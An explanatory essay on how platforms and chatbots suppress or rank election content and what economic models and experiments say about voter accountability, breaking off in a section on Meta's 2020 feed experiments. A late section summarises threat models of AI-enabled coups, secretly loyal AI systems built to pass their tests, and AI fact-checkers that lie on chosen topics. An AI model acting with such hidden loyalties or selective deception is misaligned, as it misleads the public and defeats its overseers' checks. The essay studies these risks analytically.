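# Private control over what voters see: content suppression and democratic accountability

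## How platforms decide what voters see, and why it matters for accountability

Content suppression is any act that makes material harder to see, whatever the motive and whether or not it is justified. In elections, it can mean deleting a post that gives the wrong polling date or keeping a leaked document about a minister out of search results. Much of the power to do this now belongs to platforms, which are company services that distribute other people's material, such as social networks, video sites and search engines. Platforms enforce rules on posts and accounts (moderation), and they choose and order what each user sees (ranking). Software does most of the moderation and ranking, increasingly with AI models that process text, images and video, because there is far more material than human staff could review. AI chatbots now also control some of what voters see, since people ask them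 about candidates and voting, and their developers set limits on what they will answer.

A company that can remove a false claim about an election can use the same tools to hide true evidence that somebody corrupted it. People disagree about how likely that is and how much it would matter.

### What voters need to learn

Accountability here means voters' ability to learn what those in power have done and to remove them for it. An official who abuses an office can lose it at the next election, and one who expects this may behave better beforehand. Both effects depend on information, because voters cannot punish abuses they never hear about, and an official who is confident that a story will stay hidden has little to fear from them. Human rights law contains a version of this idea. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year* (2024) cites the UN Human Rights Committee's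 view that "free communication of information and ideas about public and political issues" is essential. The Board is an independent panel that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

Electoral wrongdoing, such as ballot fraud, intimidation and falsified counts, is harder for voters to correct than ordinary corruption. If a minister takes a bribe, voters who find out can still respond at the next election, but electoral wrongdoing damages the voting process they would use to respond. The remaining remedies are recounts, court challenges, protest and the next election, if it is honest. All of these depend on evidence reaching someone who is willing to act, and the legal routes usually have deadlines of days or weeks. Delaying the evidence can therefore cause most of the harm of removing it permanently.

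Arguments about suppression often mix evidence of wrongdoing with two other classes of material, and findings about one class seldom apply to another. A poll worker's photograph of a signed tally sheet whose totals differ from the published result, for example, is evidence of electoral wrongdoing. Such evidence usually appears on or after election day, so hiding it changes few votes, but may determine whether anyone corrects the count.

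Bank records showing that a candidate took money from a contractor count as a damaging story about the candidate. They matter before the vote because they may change how people vote, but they are not evidence of whether officials ran the election properly.

Ordinary campaign and turnout material encourages people to vote, or to vote a certain way. It doesn't reveal anything, but it matters because it changes who turns out. In October 2026, for example, Meta suspended a major political Instagram account for hours during an early-voting push. *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (McSherry, 2026) discusses the case. Meta denies deliberately interfering.

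### Where material can be stopped

Suppose the poll worker posts the photograph on a social network. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise violations of the rules, score it within moments. The system may delete the post automatically if the score is high. For a moderate score, it may pass the post to a human reviewer or show it to fewer people in the meantime. Someone who collects several violations can lose the whole account, which usually hides all their earlier posts too.

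If the photograph is not removed, the software ranks it among the other posts available to each user. It estimates how likely that person is to react to each post and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed. The company can demote a post by cutting its score by some factor, so that it appears lower in most people's feeds. People call this a shadow ban when the company does not tell the author. Anyone with the post's exact address can still open it.

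If a newspaper reports on the photograph, platforms have other ways to keep voters from seeing the story. A social network can stop users from sharing the link. A search engine can drop the page from its index or rank it so low that few people reach it. An advertising platform can reject ads for the article. A chatbot can decline to discuss the allegation, or leave it out when answering a question about the election.

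These controls differ a good deal in who can tell that something has happened.

| Point of control | What the author can notice | What a reader can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Usually a notice, and the post disappears | Little, unless the reader had seen the post or follows a dead link |
| Account suspension | A notice, or a failed login | A missing profile, which regular followers may spot |
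| Demotion | Often only a fall in views, which has many innocent causes | Nothing |
| Exclusion from search | A fall in visits; a site owner can check whether the page is in the index, but not easily why it ranks low | Nothing, unless the reader searches for that exact page |
| Link blocking | An error message on posting the link | An error message on trying to share it |
| Refused advertising | A rejection notice | Nothing |
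| Chatbot refusal or omission | Nothing | An open refusal is plain; an omission is not |

The notices in the middle column depend largely on company policy. Meta now tells users when it removes their content because of a government request, as the Oversight Board had insisted. The Board has also pressed Meta to let users appeal when it demotes their posts because of a fact-checker's rating, but users can appeal only if they know about the demotion.

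When a chatbot refuses to answer, the reader may see the refusal while the underlying report's author never learns of it, which reverses the usual pattern. An open refusal at least gives the reader a reason to look for the information elsewhere.

### How few companies hold the controls

In the United States, 59% of adults get news from social media at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), based on a survey of 5,166 adults in late August 2026. Facebook is a regular source of news for 40% of adults, YouTube for 34%, Instagram for 23%, TikTok for 20% and X for 10%. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google owns YouTube, so two companies run the three biggest social sources of news. Among adults under 30, Instagram comes first at 43%, with Facebook at 40%. Far fewer adults regularly get news from the networks that have attracted people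 unhappy with moderation elsewhere, with Rumble and Truth Social at 2% each and Bluesky at 1%.

Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That total includes Messenger and WhatsApp, which people use mostly for private messages, so it overstates how many people see a feed that Meta ranks.

Search is even more concentrated. Google had 91.05% of the worldwide market in October 2026, according to StatCounter figures in Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). In the United States, Search Engine Journal puts Google's share at 84.13%, with Microsoft's Bing second at 10.52%. Searchlab also cites an estimate that 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click. For many questions, then, readers go no further than Google's own results page.

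Chatbots have begun to take some of this traffic, though one company dominates that market too. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users and handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two.

Even so, no single company is a gatekeeper for all news. When a story breaks, 36% of American adults turn first to a news organisation they prefer, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media, according to a 2025 Pew survey reported in *Breaking News Paths* (2026) by PRSA, the American public relations association. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) also describes a splintering audience, even though 84% of American adults use YouTube and 71% use Facebook. Although control is concentrated within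 each channel, a story that Facebook buried could still reach people through a newspaper, a rival network or a neighbour. A story would be almost completely suppressed only if several companies acted alike or if it depended on one of them.

### Digital gerrymandering

In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (The New Republic, 2014), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described an early and influential form of the worry, which he called digital gerrymandering. Ordinary gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Zittrain defined digital gerrymandering as a site distributing information in a way that serves its own ideological agenda, when users expect it to show them what they will find relevant.

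The article sets out a hypothetical case based on a 2010 Facebook experiment, which showed that a voting prompt in the feed could raise turnout slightly. Suppose Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, favours one candidate in a close race. Facebook can predict users' politics from the pages they "like", so he has the prompt sent only to people who probably share his preference. Nobody lies or deletes a post. The users with the most cause for complaint never receive the prompt and may never know it existed.

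Zittrain says this could stay hidden because feeds and search results have "no baseline". In January 2012 Google blacked out the logo on its home page to protest a copyright bill. Everyone could see that, and anyone who objected could switch to another search engine. Zittrain regards the threat of users leaving as the most important safeguard against abuse. That safeguard fails for a personalised feed, because there is no standard version to compare it with, and two neighbours who compare phones expect to see differences.

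Zittrain's thought experiment is limited evidence. It concerns a company deliberately using turnout material for partisan ends, and it shows that this is possible, but not that any company has done it. Zittrain also leaves out the engineers who would have to build the system, any of whom could go to a journalist.

He nevertheless opposed a new law against the practice, arguing that American companies have a constitutional right to present content as they see fit. He preferred Yale law professor Jack Balkin's idea that web companies become "information fiduciaries", with duties to users somewhat like those of doctors and lawyers to their clients. These companies would give up personalisation formulas built on their own ideological goals and let users switch personalisation off. The government could reward them with tax breaks or legal immunities. Switching personalisation off would provide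 part of the missing baseline by letting users see how their personal data had changed the feed. But it would not expose a demotion that applied to everyone, and a company could bury a tally sheet that way without personalisation.

### The argument in four claims

Zittrain's scenario concerns a company deliberately using its own prompts. The argument that private control over what voters see endangers accountability is broader, because it also covers the suppression of other people's evidence, whether deliberate or accidental. It rests on four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

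1. The capacity exists. A company can stop or bury a particular kind of political material on a service that many voters use. Given the controls and the usage figures above, this is the easiest claim to accept, though how completely a company can do it is less clear.

2. Motive, outside pressure or error could turn that capacity on true evidence. An owner may want one side to win. Governments press platforms to remove lawful content, sometimes on the pretext that it breaks the platform's own rules, and the Oversight Board describes this as especially common during elections. Error requires no ill will at all. Meta took down large numbers of posts containing an Iranian protest slogan, "death to Khamenei", as incitement, before the Board ruled that the phrase was political rhetoric and should stay up.

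3. The act could go unnoticed. Demotion leaves authors guessing and readers unaware, so detection falls to outsiders with data. Their access has been limited and uneven, and most of their research covers Western, English-speaking democracies, according to Tech Policy Press' *There is more online election discourse than ever but researchers see less*. Suppression in a small country with its own language would probably have the fewest people looking for it.

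4. It could change an outcome. Enough voters, or a court or an election authority, would have acted differently had they seen the material. That depends on the margin, on whether the material arrived by another route and on whether people would have believed it.

The more a platform's suppression affects an election, the harder it tends to be to hide. Deleting a story that everybody is discussing might matter a great deal, but people would notice within the hour. A slight demotion may go unnoticed for years and move very few votes. Suppression is dangerous when a small act that few people notice is enough to matter, as in a very close race, or when only a handful of people hold a piece of evidence and it has not yet reached a newspaper.

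### The case for moderation

The counterargument is that democratic accountability depends on platforms using their power to suppress content. For example, a post might falsely tell voters in one district that polling day has moved, or that ballots marked in black ink will not count. People who believe it lose their vote, and a correction the next morning cannot restore it, so removing the post quickly is close to the only remedy.

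Incitement to violence can undermine an election more directly than hiding information can. The Oversight Board found that Meta should have acted faster against posts that encouraged or legitimised violence, both around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and in a Brazilian election case. It also required Meta to remove a post in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened the opposition with violence some months before a scheduled election. A ruler who frightens rivals out of politics escapes accountability to voters, just as one who hides a scandal does. The danger has not receded. *Nine Things Platforms Could Do Now to Help Blunt Political Violence* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that threats against American officials had reached unprecedented levels before the 2026 midterms, though it places much of the cause outside social media.

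False fraud claims, meaning allegations of electoral wrongdoing that courts, audits or other good evidence have disproved, do a different kind of damage. A defeated incumbent can use them to justify staying in office, and voters who hear them after every election can no longer recognise when an election really has been stolen.

Leaving everything up would not ensure that voters see the poll worker's photograph either. It would compete with forgeries, old pictures under new captions and posts from coordinated accounts, all of which AI has made cheaper to produce. Platforms would also still rank posts, and ranking favours whatever gets a reaction. The Oversight Board holds Meta's feed and recommendation algorithms partly responsible for the spread of disinformation by networks of influencers, which has sometimes led to violence offline. Mob abuse can also drive witnesses off a platform, making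 them as hard to hear as if the company had suspended them.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Courts and auditors can take weeks to establish that a fraud claim is false, while a moderation system has minutes or hours. On election night a genuine tally sheet and a forged one may look alike, and a rule strict enough to catch most forgeries will probably catch some genuine sheets. The Oversight Board holds that falsehood alone cannot justify a restriction and that companies should remove political content only where necessary to prevent real harm offline. It prefers labels to removal for AI-generated material that breaks no other rule. A label would keep a photograph of a tally sheet visible while officials checked it. Labeling is much less effective against a false polling date, because a voter who skips the label may still stay home on election day.

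## Theoretical models of silence, concentration and voter judgement

Economists have a standard model of how people in power can hide evidence from voters without formal censorship. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) analyses when a government can keep a legally free press quiet through capture, which means getting an information outlet to stay silent by payment, favour or threat. The model explains why the number of independent outlets might matter so much, and it can be used to calculate what voters should conclude when they hear nothing.

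### Buying silence

The model has an incumbent, several news outlets and the voters. A good incumbent delivers a benefit to voters and a bad one delivers nothing, but voters cannot tell which they have before the election, because policies such as wars and new infrastructure take years to show results. Events then run in this order:

1. If the incumbent is bad, the outlets may find proof. Either all of them find it or none do. They never find anything against a good incumbent, and they cannot invent stories.
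2. The incumbent, who knows what they have found, privately offers each outlet something for its silence. It may be cash, or a regulation that helps another of the owner's businesses.
3. Each outlet either accepts and hides the proof, or refuses and publishes. Those that publish split the audience for the story equally.
4. Voters keep the incumbent or pick a challenger about whom they know nothing. A report in a single outlet is enough to inform them all.

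The incumbent silences the press when

n × τ × a ≤ r

where n is the number of outlets, a is what the whole audience for the story is worth, and r is what another term is worth to the incumbent. The remaining symbol, τ (tau), is what the incumbent must spend to deliver one pound's worth of benefit to an outlet. It is high where the law makes bribery risky and low where the state owns the newspapers.

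To silence the press, the incumbent must pay every outlet the full value a, even though an outlet that publishes alongside four others earns only a fifth of a. The incumbent has no reason to buy four outlets and leave the fifth free to inform everybody, so any outlet that gets an offer can assume that the others are being paid off too. If it refuses, it will be the only one to publish the story and will collect the whole audience. Each outlet can reason this way, so none will accept less than a.

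Suppose the audience is worth £10 million, another term is worth £30 million, and τ is 1. Silencing a single outlet costs £10 million, so the incumbent pays. Silencing five costs £50 million, which is more than another term is worth, so the incumbent pays none of them and the story comes out. If each of the five would accept its £2 million share of the audience's value, silencing them all would cost £10 million, the same as silencing one, and having more outlets would not help prevent suppression.

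Five outlets are not always enough to prevent suppression, though. Suppose a change in regulation is worth £10 million to an owner and costs the incumbent only £5 million in money and reputation. Then τ is 0.5, and silencing all five outlets costs £25 million, which the incumbent can afford.

Besley and Prat checked the model against data from 88 countries. Where the state owned at least 30% of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where five owners held more than three-quarters of the market, the figures were 10.8 and 5.3 years. Corruption was also worse in both groups. They warn against inferring causation from these comparisons, and a long-serving ruler may well have taken over the newspapers rather than survived because of them. The Peruvian records they cite are closer to direct evidence. Alberto Fujimori's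 intelligence chief documented the bribes he paid, and the media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians did.

### What voters can infer from silence

Suppose 20% of incumbents are bad and a free press exposes half of them. Out of 100 incumbents, 80 are good and have nothing reported against them, and the press exposes ten of the 20 bad ones. Voters hear nothing against the remaining 90, ten of whom are bad. Silence from a free press is therefore mildly good news about an incumbent, because it lowers the probability that the incumbent is bad from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%.

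Under full capture the press exposes none of the 100 incumbents, 20 of whom are bad, so the probability that any given incumbent is bad stays at 20%. Voters in the model know the press is captured, so they infer nothing from its silence and are not misled. But they lose the chance to replace ten bad incumbents, as they would with a free press. Eight of the ten unknown challengers would turn out to be good, raising the share of good politicians in the next term from 80% to 88%.

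Besley and Prat show that voters cannot keep punishing silence by voting out every incumbent they hear nothing about. An incumbent who is going to lose anyway has no reason to pay for silence, so the press would be free again. Silence would then once again suggest that the incumbent is good, and voters would want to keep them.

Real voters seldom know whether anyone is hiding information from them. If they think there is a 50% chance that the press is fully captured, the same arithmetic gives a 16% probability that the incumbent is bad when the press is silent. Voters who wrongly believe that the press is free are worse off, because they will estimate the probability at 11% when the correct figure is 20%. Demotion on a platform can leave voters with a similar false belief that nothing is being suppressed.

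The philosopher Sanford Goldberg gives an everyday example of reasoning from silence in the Illinois Times. A friend refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. He was wrong, but the same reasoning works well for a sports fan who wants to know whether a team has traded its star player. The inference is sound only if someone reliable is covering the subject, enough time has passed for a report to appear, and the report can reach the person drawing the conclusion. When a platform buries a newspaper's story, only the last condition fails. Voters who know that the reporters have done their work may then feel even more certain that there was nothing to find.

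What silence implies also depends on who is silent. An opposition newspaper would want to publish proof against the government, so its silence suggests that it has none, but readers learn very little from the silence of a pro-government one. A feed's omissions are harder to interpret than either newspaper's silence, because most users do not know what the feed's owner would like them to see.

Besley and Prat extend the model to let bad incumbents choose how much to steal. They find that a country without scandals may have either a very independent press, which deters politicians from stealing, or a very pliable one.

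### How well platforms fit the model

Platforms mostly distribute what other people report, so they have less to lose by suppressing a story than the outlet that broke it. A newspaper that drops its own scoop loses the readers who would have bought the paper for it, but a social network that buries the same scoop loses almost nothing, because people open the app for many reasons and other posts fill the feed. A government can also do a large company a valuable favour while giving up little itself, for instance by dropping a lawsuit. Both a and τ may therefore be low.

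On the other hand, the newspaper and the rival networks also have the story. An incumbent who has captured one platform would have to silence them too, unless the voters who matter would have seen the story only on that platform.

The model also leaves out employees, who could expose a platform that hides a story. The relevant n may therefore be the number of people who could independently reveal the secret, which is much larger than the number of companies. Employees are only roughly comparable to companies, because a whistleblower risks a career and a lawsuit and seldom earns much in return. Counting companies can also overstate their independence, since different platforms may make the same mistakes.

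The assumption that outlets cannot invent stories fits platforms worst. It makes everything published in the model true, so suppression can only do harm. The model therefore leaves out the case for moderation, which rests on removing falsehoods such as forged tally sheets and false polling dates.

*Social Media and Press Freedom* (Kocak and Kıbrıs, 2022) models an incumbent who faces one large news outlet and one small one. Without social media, the incumbent can capture the large outlet and ignore the small one. Social media carry the small outlet's reports to the large one's audience, which makes the small outlet a threat to the incumbent. The large outlet also loses more readers by staying silent, so it costs more to capture. The incumbent can then no longer tolerate a few critical outlets, and must either give up control or silence them all. Data from 160 countries between 2000 and 2015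 fit this pattern. Wider internet access was associated with more press freedom in countries whose press was already free in 2000, and with less in countries whose press was partly free.

That result depends on social media passing reports along. An incumbent with influence over the platform could restore the older, cheaper arrangement by letting the small newspaper print what it likes but stopping its stories from spreading. The press would still look free if judged by the number of newspapers.

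### When more outlets make capture easier

*The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) describes captured systems with dozens or even hundreds of outlets, none of which seriously challenges those in power. This is hard to explain with Besley and Prat's formula, which implies that hundreds of outlets would be too expensive to capture. Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, trace the difficulty to two of the formula's assumptions.

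Trombetta and Rossignoli relax two assumptions, that a single report informs every voter and that an outlet's profits rise in proportion to its readership. They divide voters into those who look for political news wherever it appears and those who follow one outlet for sport or gossip and see only the politics it happens to carry. If fewer than half of voters belong to the first group, an incumbent can leave some outlets free to report and still win, because only half of the electorate has to stay uninformed. They also allow profits to rise faster than readership, as can happen when outlets sell advertising.

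In their worked example, 40% of voters look for political news, profits grow with the square of readership, and the office is worth 1. Their formula gives these costs:

| Outlets | Outlets the incumbent must silence | Price of each | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Capture |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | Capture |
| 5 | 5 | 0.256 | 1.28 | Free press |
| 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Capture |

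The incumbent's total payment rises with the number of outlets up to five, much as Besley and Prat would expect. With six, the incumbent can leave one free to publish the story. That outlet informs the interested 40% and a sixth of the remaining 60%, which is exactly half of the electorate, and the incumbent wins ties in the model. Any other outlet that refused the money would have to share the interested readers with the free outlet, so its price falls by more than two-thirds and capture becomes cheap again.

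The sharp jump at six comes from the particular numbers, but the reasoning behind it is more general, and some evidence supports it. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite French research in which a new local newspaper cut existing papers' circulation by nearly 20% and their revenues by around 40%, which would leave them more open to political money. Another study found that the arrival of a newspaper in Italian towns made incumbents more likely to win re-election. Trombetta and Rossignoli also note that Peru's intelligence chief bribed the outlets with the largest audiences rather than the whole industry.

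Many people who scroll through a feed resemble voters who follow the news for the sport, since they see whatever politics the ranking shows them. A platform could keep a story from them while the minority who follow politics closely read it elsewhere and assume that everyone knows. This partial suppression can be enough to decide an election, even if some newspapers still report the story. Breaking the large platforms into many small ones would not necessarily help if the small ones had little money.

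### A platform with its own agenda

The outlets in all these models care only about money, but a platform's owner may also care who wins. *Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) studies a monopoly platform that wants candidate A to win, regardless of who is better. Each voter has outside information that points to the better candidate 55% of the time. Without the platform, a large electorate would almost certainly choose the better candidate because individual errors cancel out, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem (1785).

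The platform adds a private message to each voter. If A is better, everyone hears that A is better. If B is better, 70% of voters still hear that A is better, and 30% hear that B is. Voters know this rule and allow for it, but a message favouring A is still weak evidence for A. Voters who hear it become 64% confident that A is better if they already leaned towards A, and 54% confident if they leaned towards B, so both groups vote for A. Even when B is better, 70% of the electorate votes for A, so A always wins.

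The scheme depends on sending different messages to different people. If a newspaper followed the same rule but sent all its readers one message, B would win 30% of the time when B was better. The platform can tell 30% of voters the truth in every election and still get the result it wants. Voters could defeat this particular scheme by comparing messages. The platform tells someone that B is better only when that is true, so a single voter who showed that message to the others would prove it to them. Personalised feeds, which lack the baseline that Zittrain described, discourage this comparison.

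No scheme of this kind can swing the vote once voters' own information is more than about 71% accurate. Between 67% and 71%, the only schemes that work send more wrong messages in favour of B than in favour of A, the owner's favourite, so an outsider looking for a tilt towards A would find the reverse. The model makes the strong assumptions that the platform has no rival, never departs from its rule, and knows who the better candidate is. An owner also has commercial reasons to hold back, since open partisanship would drive away many users and anger the next government.

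A feed can become politically lopsided even if the platform has no political agenda. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform that removes only abusive posts, regardless of their politics. The remaining civil posts get more exposure, and because users dislike material from the other side, members of a political minority may find the platform less welcoming and post less. From outside, the result looks like censorship of the minority, even though the platform treats everyone alike and some of the missing posts were never written.

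### Removing falsehoods as a way to knowledge

When some stories are false, removing content can leave people better informed. If 100 photographs of tally sheets circulate after an election and half are forgeries, a reader who believes every sheet they see will be right half the time. If moderators remove 40 of the forgeries and mistakenly take down five genuine sheets, 45 genuine and ten forged ones remain, and the same reader will be right 82% of the time. Removal can also prevent excessive doubt, because readers who think most such photographs are fake will ignore the real ones.

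The formal case for removal also depends on concentration. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (2024) models a propagandist who chooses how often to deceive and a platform that bans sources which do so too often. If there is no other platform, a ban would leave the propagandist with no audience, so the propagandist stays within the limit and users get better information. A rival platform with looser rules would give the propagandist another way to reach an audience. But in Besley and Prat's model a single outlet is cheap to capture, so anyone who wants more platforms as a protection against capture has to accept weaker moderation.

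The philosophical objection to removing content is that someone must be trusted with power over the evidence. A reader already depends on the speaker's honesty and competence. Moderation makes the reader also depend on a third party, who decides which speakers the reader hears. If nearly every election expert on a network says that a count was sound, their agreement is strong evidence, because experts who disagreed would have said so. If the company removes experts who disagree, the agreement is much weaker evidence, even when it is correct.

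Even if moderators were careful and did not abuse their power, a reader who cannot rule out that they produced the agreement has less reason to rely on it. Similarly, the more likely a platform would be to hide a true allegation, the less a voter learns from not seeing one. Incomplete removal can also mislead readers, because those who know that a platform takes down forgeries may give too much credit to one that it missed.

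Even when a platform removes nothing, it still ranks posts, and groups with many fake accounts can manufacture agreement. Defenders of removal can rightly point this out to anyone who imagines a feed that nobody controls, but it does not show that removal is the best way for a platform to use its control. Labelling a post instead lets outsiders check the company's judgement, though the company still exercises power over how people read the evidence.

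Moderators with a low overall error rate can still leave voters misled, depending on which genuine items they remove. In the example above, they wrongly removed five genuine sheets out of 50. If those five were a random selection, the other 45 would probably reveal any large fraud. If all five came from the one district where officials had falsified the count, readers would be wrong about the election, even though they would be right about the average photograph more often than before.

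### From hidden stories to lasting control

Writers on catastrophic AI risk extend the concern from a single election to a society's whole future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes two ways in which a few sources could come to control the information people trust. The few organisations able to build the best AI systems could use them to spread their preferred account of events. Alternatively, if everyone has such systems, falsehoods may become so common that people rely on only the few sources they still trust.

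Hendrycks and co-authors suggest that censorship could begin as a well-intentioned effort to help with fact-checking. Governments or others might then build fact-checking systems that correct most common misconceptions but give false answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as a particular country's human rights violations. People would believe the false answers because the systems were accurate on everything else. Even honest systems could leave the public unable to judge the truth without them. Hendrycks and co-authors add that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could help a small group "lock in" its control, perhaps permanently. They also warn that governments afraid of terrorists using AI might restrict it to a trusted few, and so cause this lock-in themselves.

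*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more specific about which safeguards would fail. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse or talk. Soldiers have declined to join coups, and corporate whistleblowers have made misconduct harder to hide. Replacing these people with AI systems loyal to one leader would remove that check, including inside bodies such as electoral commissions. A company's chief executive might also build secretly loyal systems that would pass their tests and later serve the executive. Control over information could also help a coup directly. Coups often succeed by making resistance look hopeless, and someone who controlled the AI system that officers relied on for advice could tell them all at once that the coup had already won.

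How well Besley and Prat's model fits platforms depends partly on whether a platform could keep a large suppression secret. One of the main reasons to doubt that it could is that many employees would know. If AI systems write the filters, apply them and answer the complaints, the number of people who could expose the company may shrink to a few executives. Suppression would then become cheaper and safer for the company even if the number of platforms stayed the same. This would require AI systems that can do these jobs and obey the company, but not superhuman persuasion or robot soldiers.

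Permanent control requires much more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that an argument for it must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For control over trusted information to be permanent, most people would have to depend on a few AI systems whose controllers wanted to hide the same things. Rival developers, foreign newspapers, courts and surviving witnesses would all have to fail to correct this, and keep failing through changes of leadership and technology. The AI systems would also have to remain obedient throughout. Forethought argues that AI could preserve a coup leader's goals far into the future, but its argument concerns systems much more capable than those of April 2025, and it expects that precautions could reduce the danger to very low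 levels.

Experts take the broader risk of power centralisation seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, includes it among the risks they rated for catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The category covers wealth and resources as well as power, so the ratings are weak evidence about control of information in particular. Forethought addresses the missing steps more directly by proposing that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share advanced capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them.

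## Experiments that change what people see

The models above assume that changing what voters see changes what they believe or do. Researchers can test this by altering the feeds or search results of randomly chosen people and comparing those people with others who see the usual ones. They choose at random because people who see different things online usually differ in other ways too, such as age and party.

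### A turnout message on Facebook

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran the experiment that later inspired the digital gerrymandering scenario. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. Facebook randomly divided its adult American users into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users instead of relying on what people said about voting.

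Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. Without the faces, the message made no measurable difference. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through close friends who saw it. The second figure is less certain because it comes from multiplying a very small effect per friend by about ten close friends for each user.

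Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with 15 million users whom they could match to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among those who got the full set of messages and 73.91% among those who got none, a gap that chance could explain. After adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated an increase of 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the messages produced 270,000 extra votes in total, two-thirds of them cast by friends of people who received the messages.

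Facebook chose the recipients at random, so neither experiment favoured a party. Together they are good evidence that a platform can change turnout, though only by a fraction of a percentage point.

### Search results in a different order

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments on search rankings in 2015, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. They called their finding the search engine manipulation effect.

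In each of the first three experiments, 102 people in San Diego read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone had access to the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a third saw an order that favoured neither.

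The number of people who supported the favoured candidate rose by 48%, 63% and 37% in the first three experiments. In the third, the researchers disguised the bias by moving a page that favoured the other candidate up to third place, and no participant showed signs of noticing it. The fourth experiment, run online with 2,100 Americans, also produced a 37% rise. The fifth recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election. These voters knew the three main candidates well, and the rise was only 10.6%.

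Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that these percentages exaggerate the effect because they divide the number of new supporters by the number of existing supporters, not by the number of participants. In India, 728 of the 2,150 participants preferred the favoured candidate before searching and 805 did afterwards. That is a rise of 10.6%, but the 77 additional supporters are less than 4% of the sample. Zweig puts the range at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. The 80% figure that Epstein has often quoted comes from moderate Republicans in the American sample, one of many subgroups the researchers compared. Anyone who compares enough small groups will find some large numbers by chance.

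In *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (The Daily Beast, 2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung doubt that the laboratory results carry over to real elections. The researchers told people to look up the candidates and asked for their views again straight afterwards, so participants may have thought they were supposed to report what they had just read. The rankings were also much more lopsided than real ones. Participants had to reach the fourth or fifth page of results to find anything that strongly favoured the other candidate. Gelman and Fung still found the study interesting, because all 60 comparisons went in the predicted direction.

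Epstein's group has replied to part of this criticism with experiments on repeated exposure. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) describes earlier experiments, on simulations of Google, X and Amazon's Alexa, in which the effects of several biased sessions added up. But the simulations included no rival campaign or sceptical friend to push the other way.

Warning people that search rankings were biased reduced the rankings' effect on support for candidates but did not remove it. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested 3,600 people in 39 countries with search results about the 2015 British election. Biased rankings raised support for the favoured candidate by 39%. The increase fell to 22% when a banner told users that the ranking was biased, and to 14% when a mark beside each result also showed whom it favoured.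 Only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the effect.

To show how biased search rankings could decide an election, Epstein and Robertson suppose that 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and the rankings raise the favoured candidate's support among the undecided by 25%. Multiplying the three gives 2%, the largest lead the search engine could overturn. Using the Indian figure of 10.6% instead of 25% lowers this to less than 1%.

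### Answers in place of links

Chatbots give readers an answer where a search engine gives a list of links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) was an early test of something similar, an answer box shown with biased search results. In its first experiment, 208 people saw only the results and 213 also saw the box. Support for the candidate the results favoured rose by 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But people who saw the box opened fewer pages, an average of 3.35 compared with 4.25. If direct answers discourage people from reading further, they also make people less likely to discover what an answer left out.

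The experiment is a poor guide to how persuasive a modern chatbot could be, because an answer box cannot hold a conversation or respond to a reader's doubts. The experiment also tested a slanted answer, not the omission of a true allegation. Omission could work on people who would resist persuasion, because it withholds a reason to change their minds instead of offering one.

### Switching off the feed at Meta

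Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to work with outside academics on experiments with real users, as UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) describes. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023).

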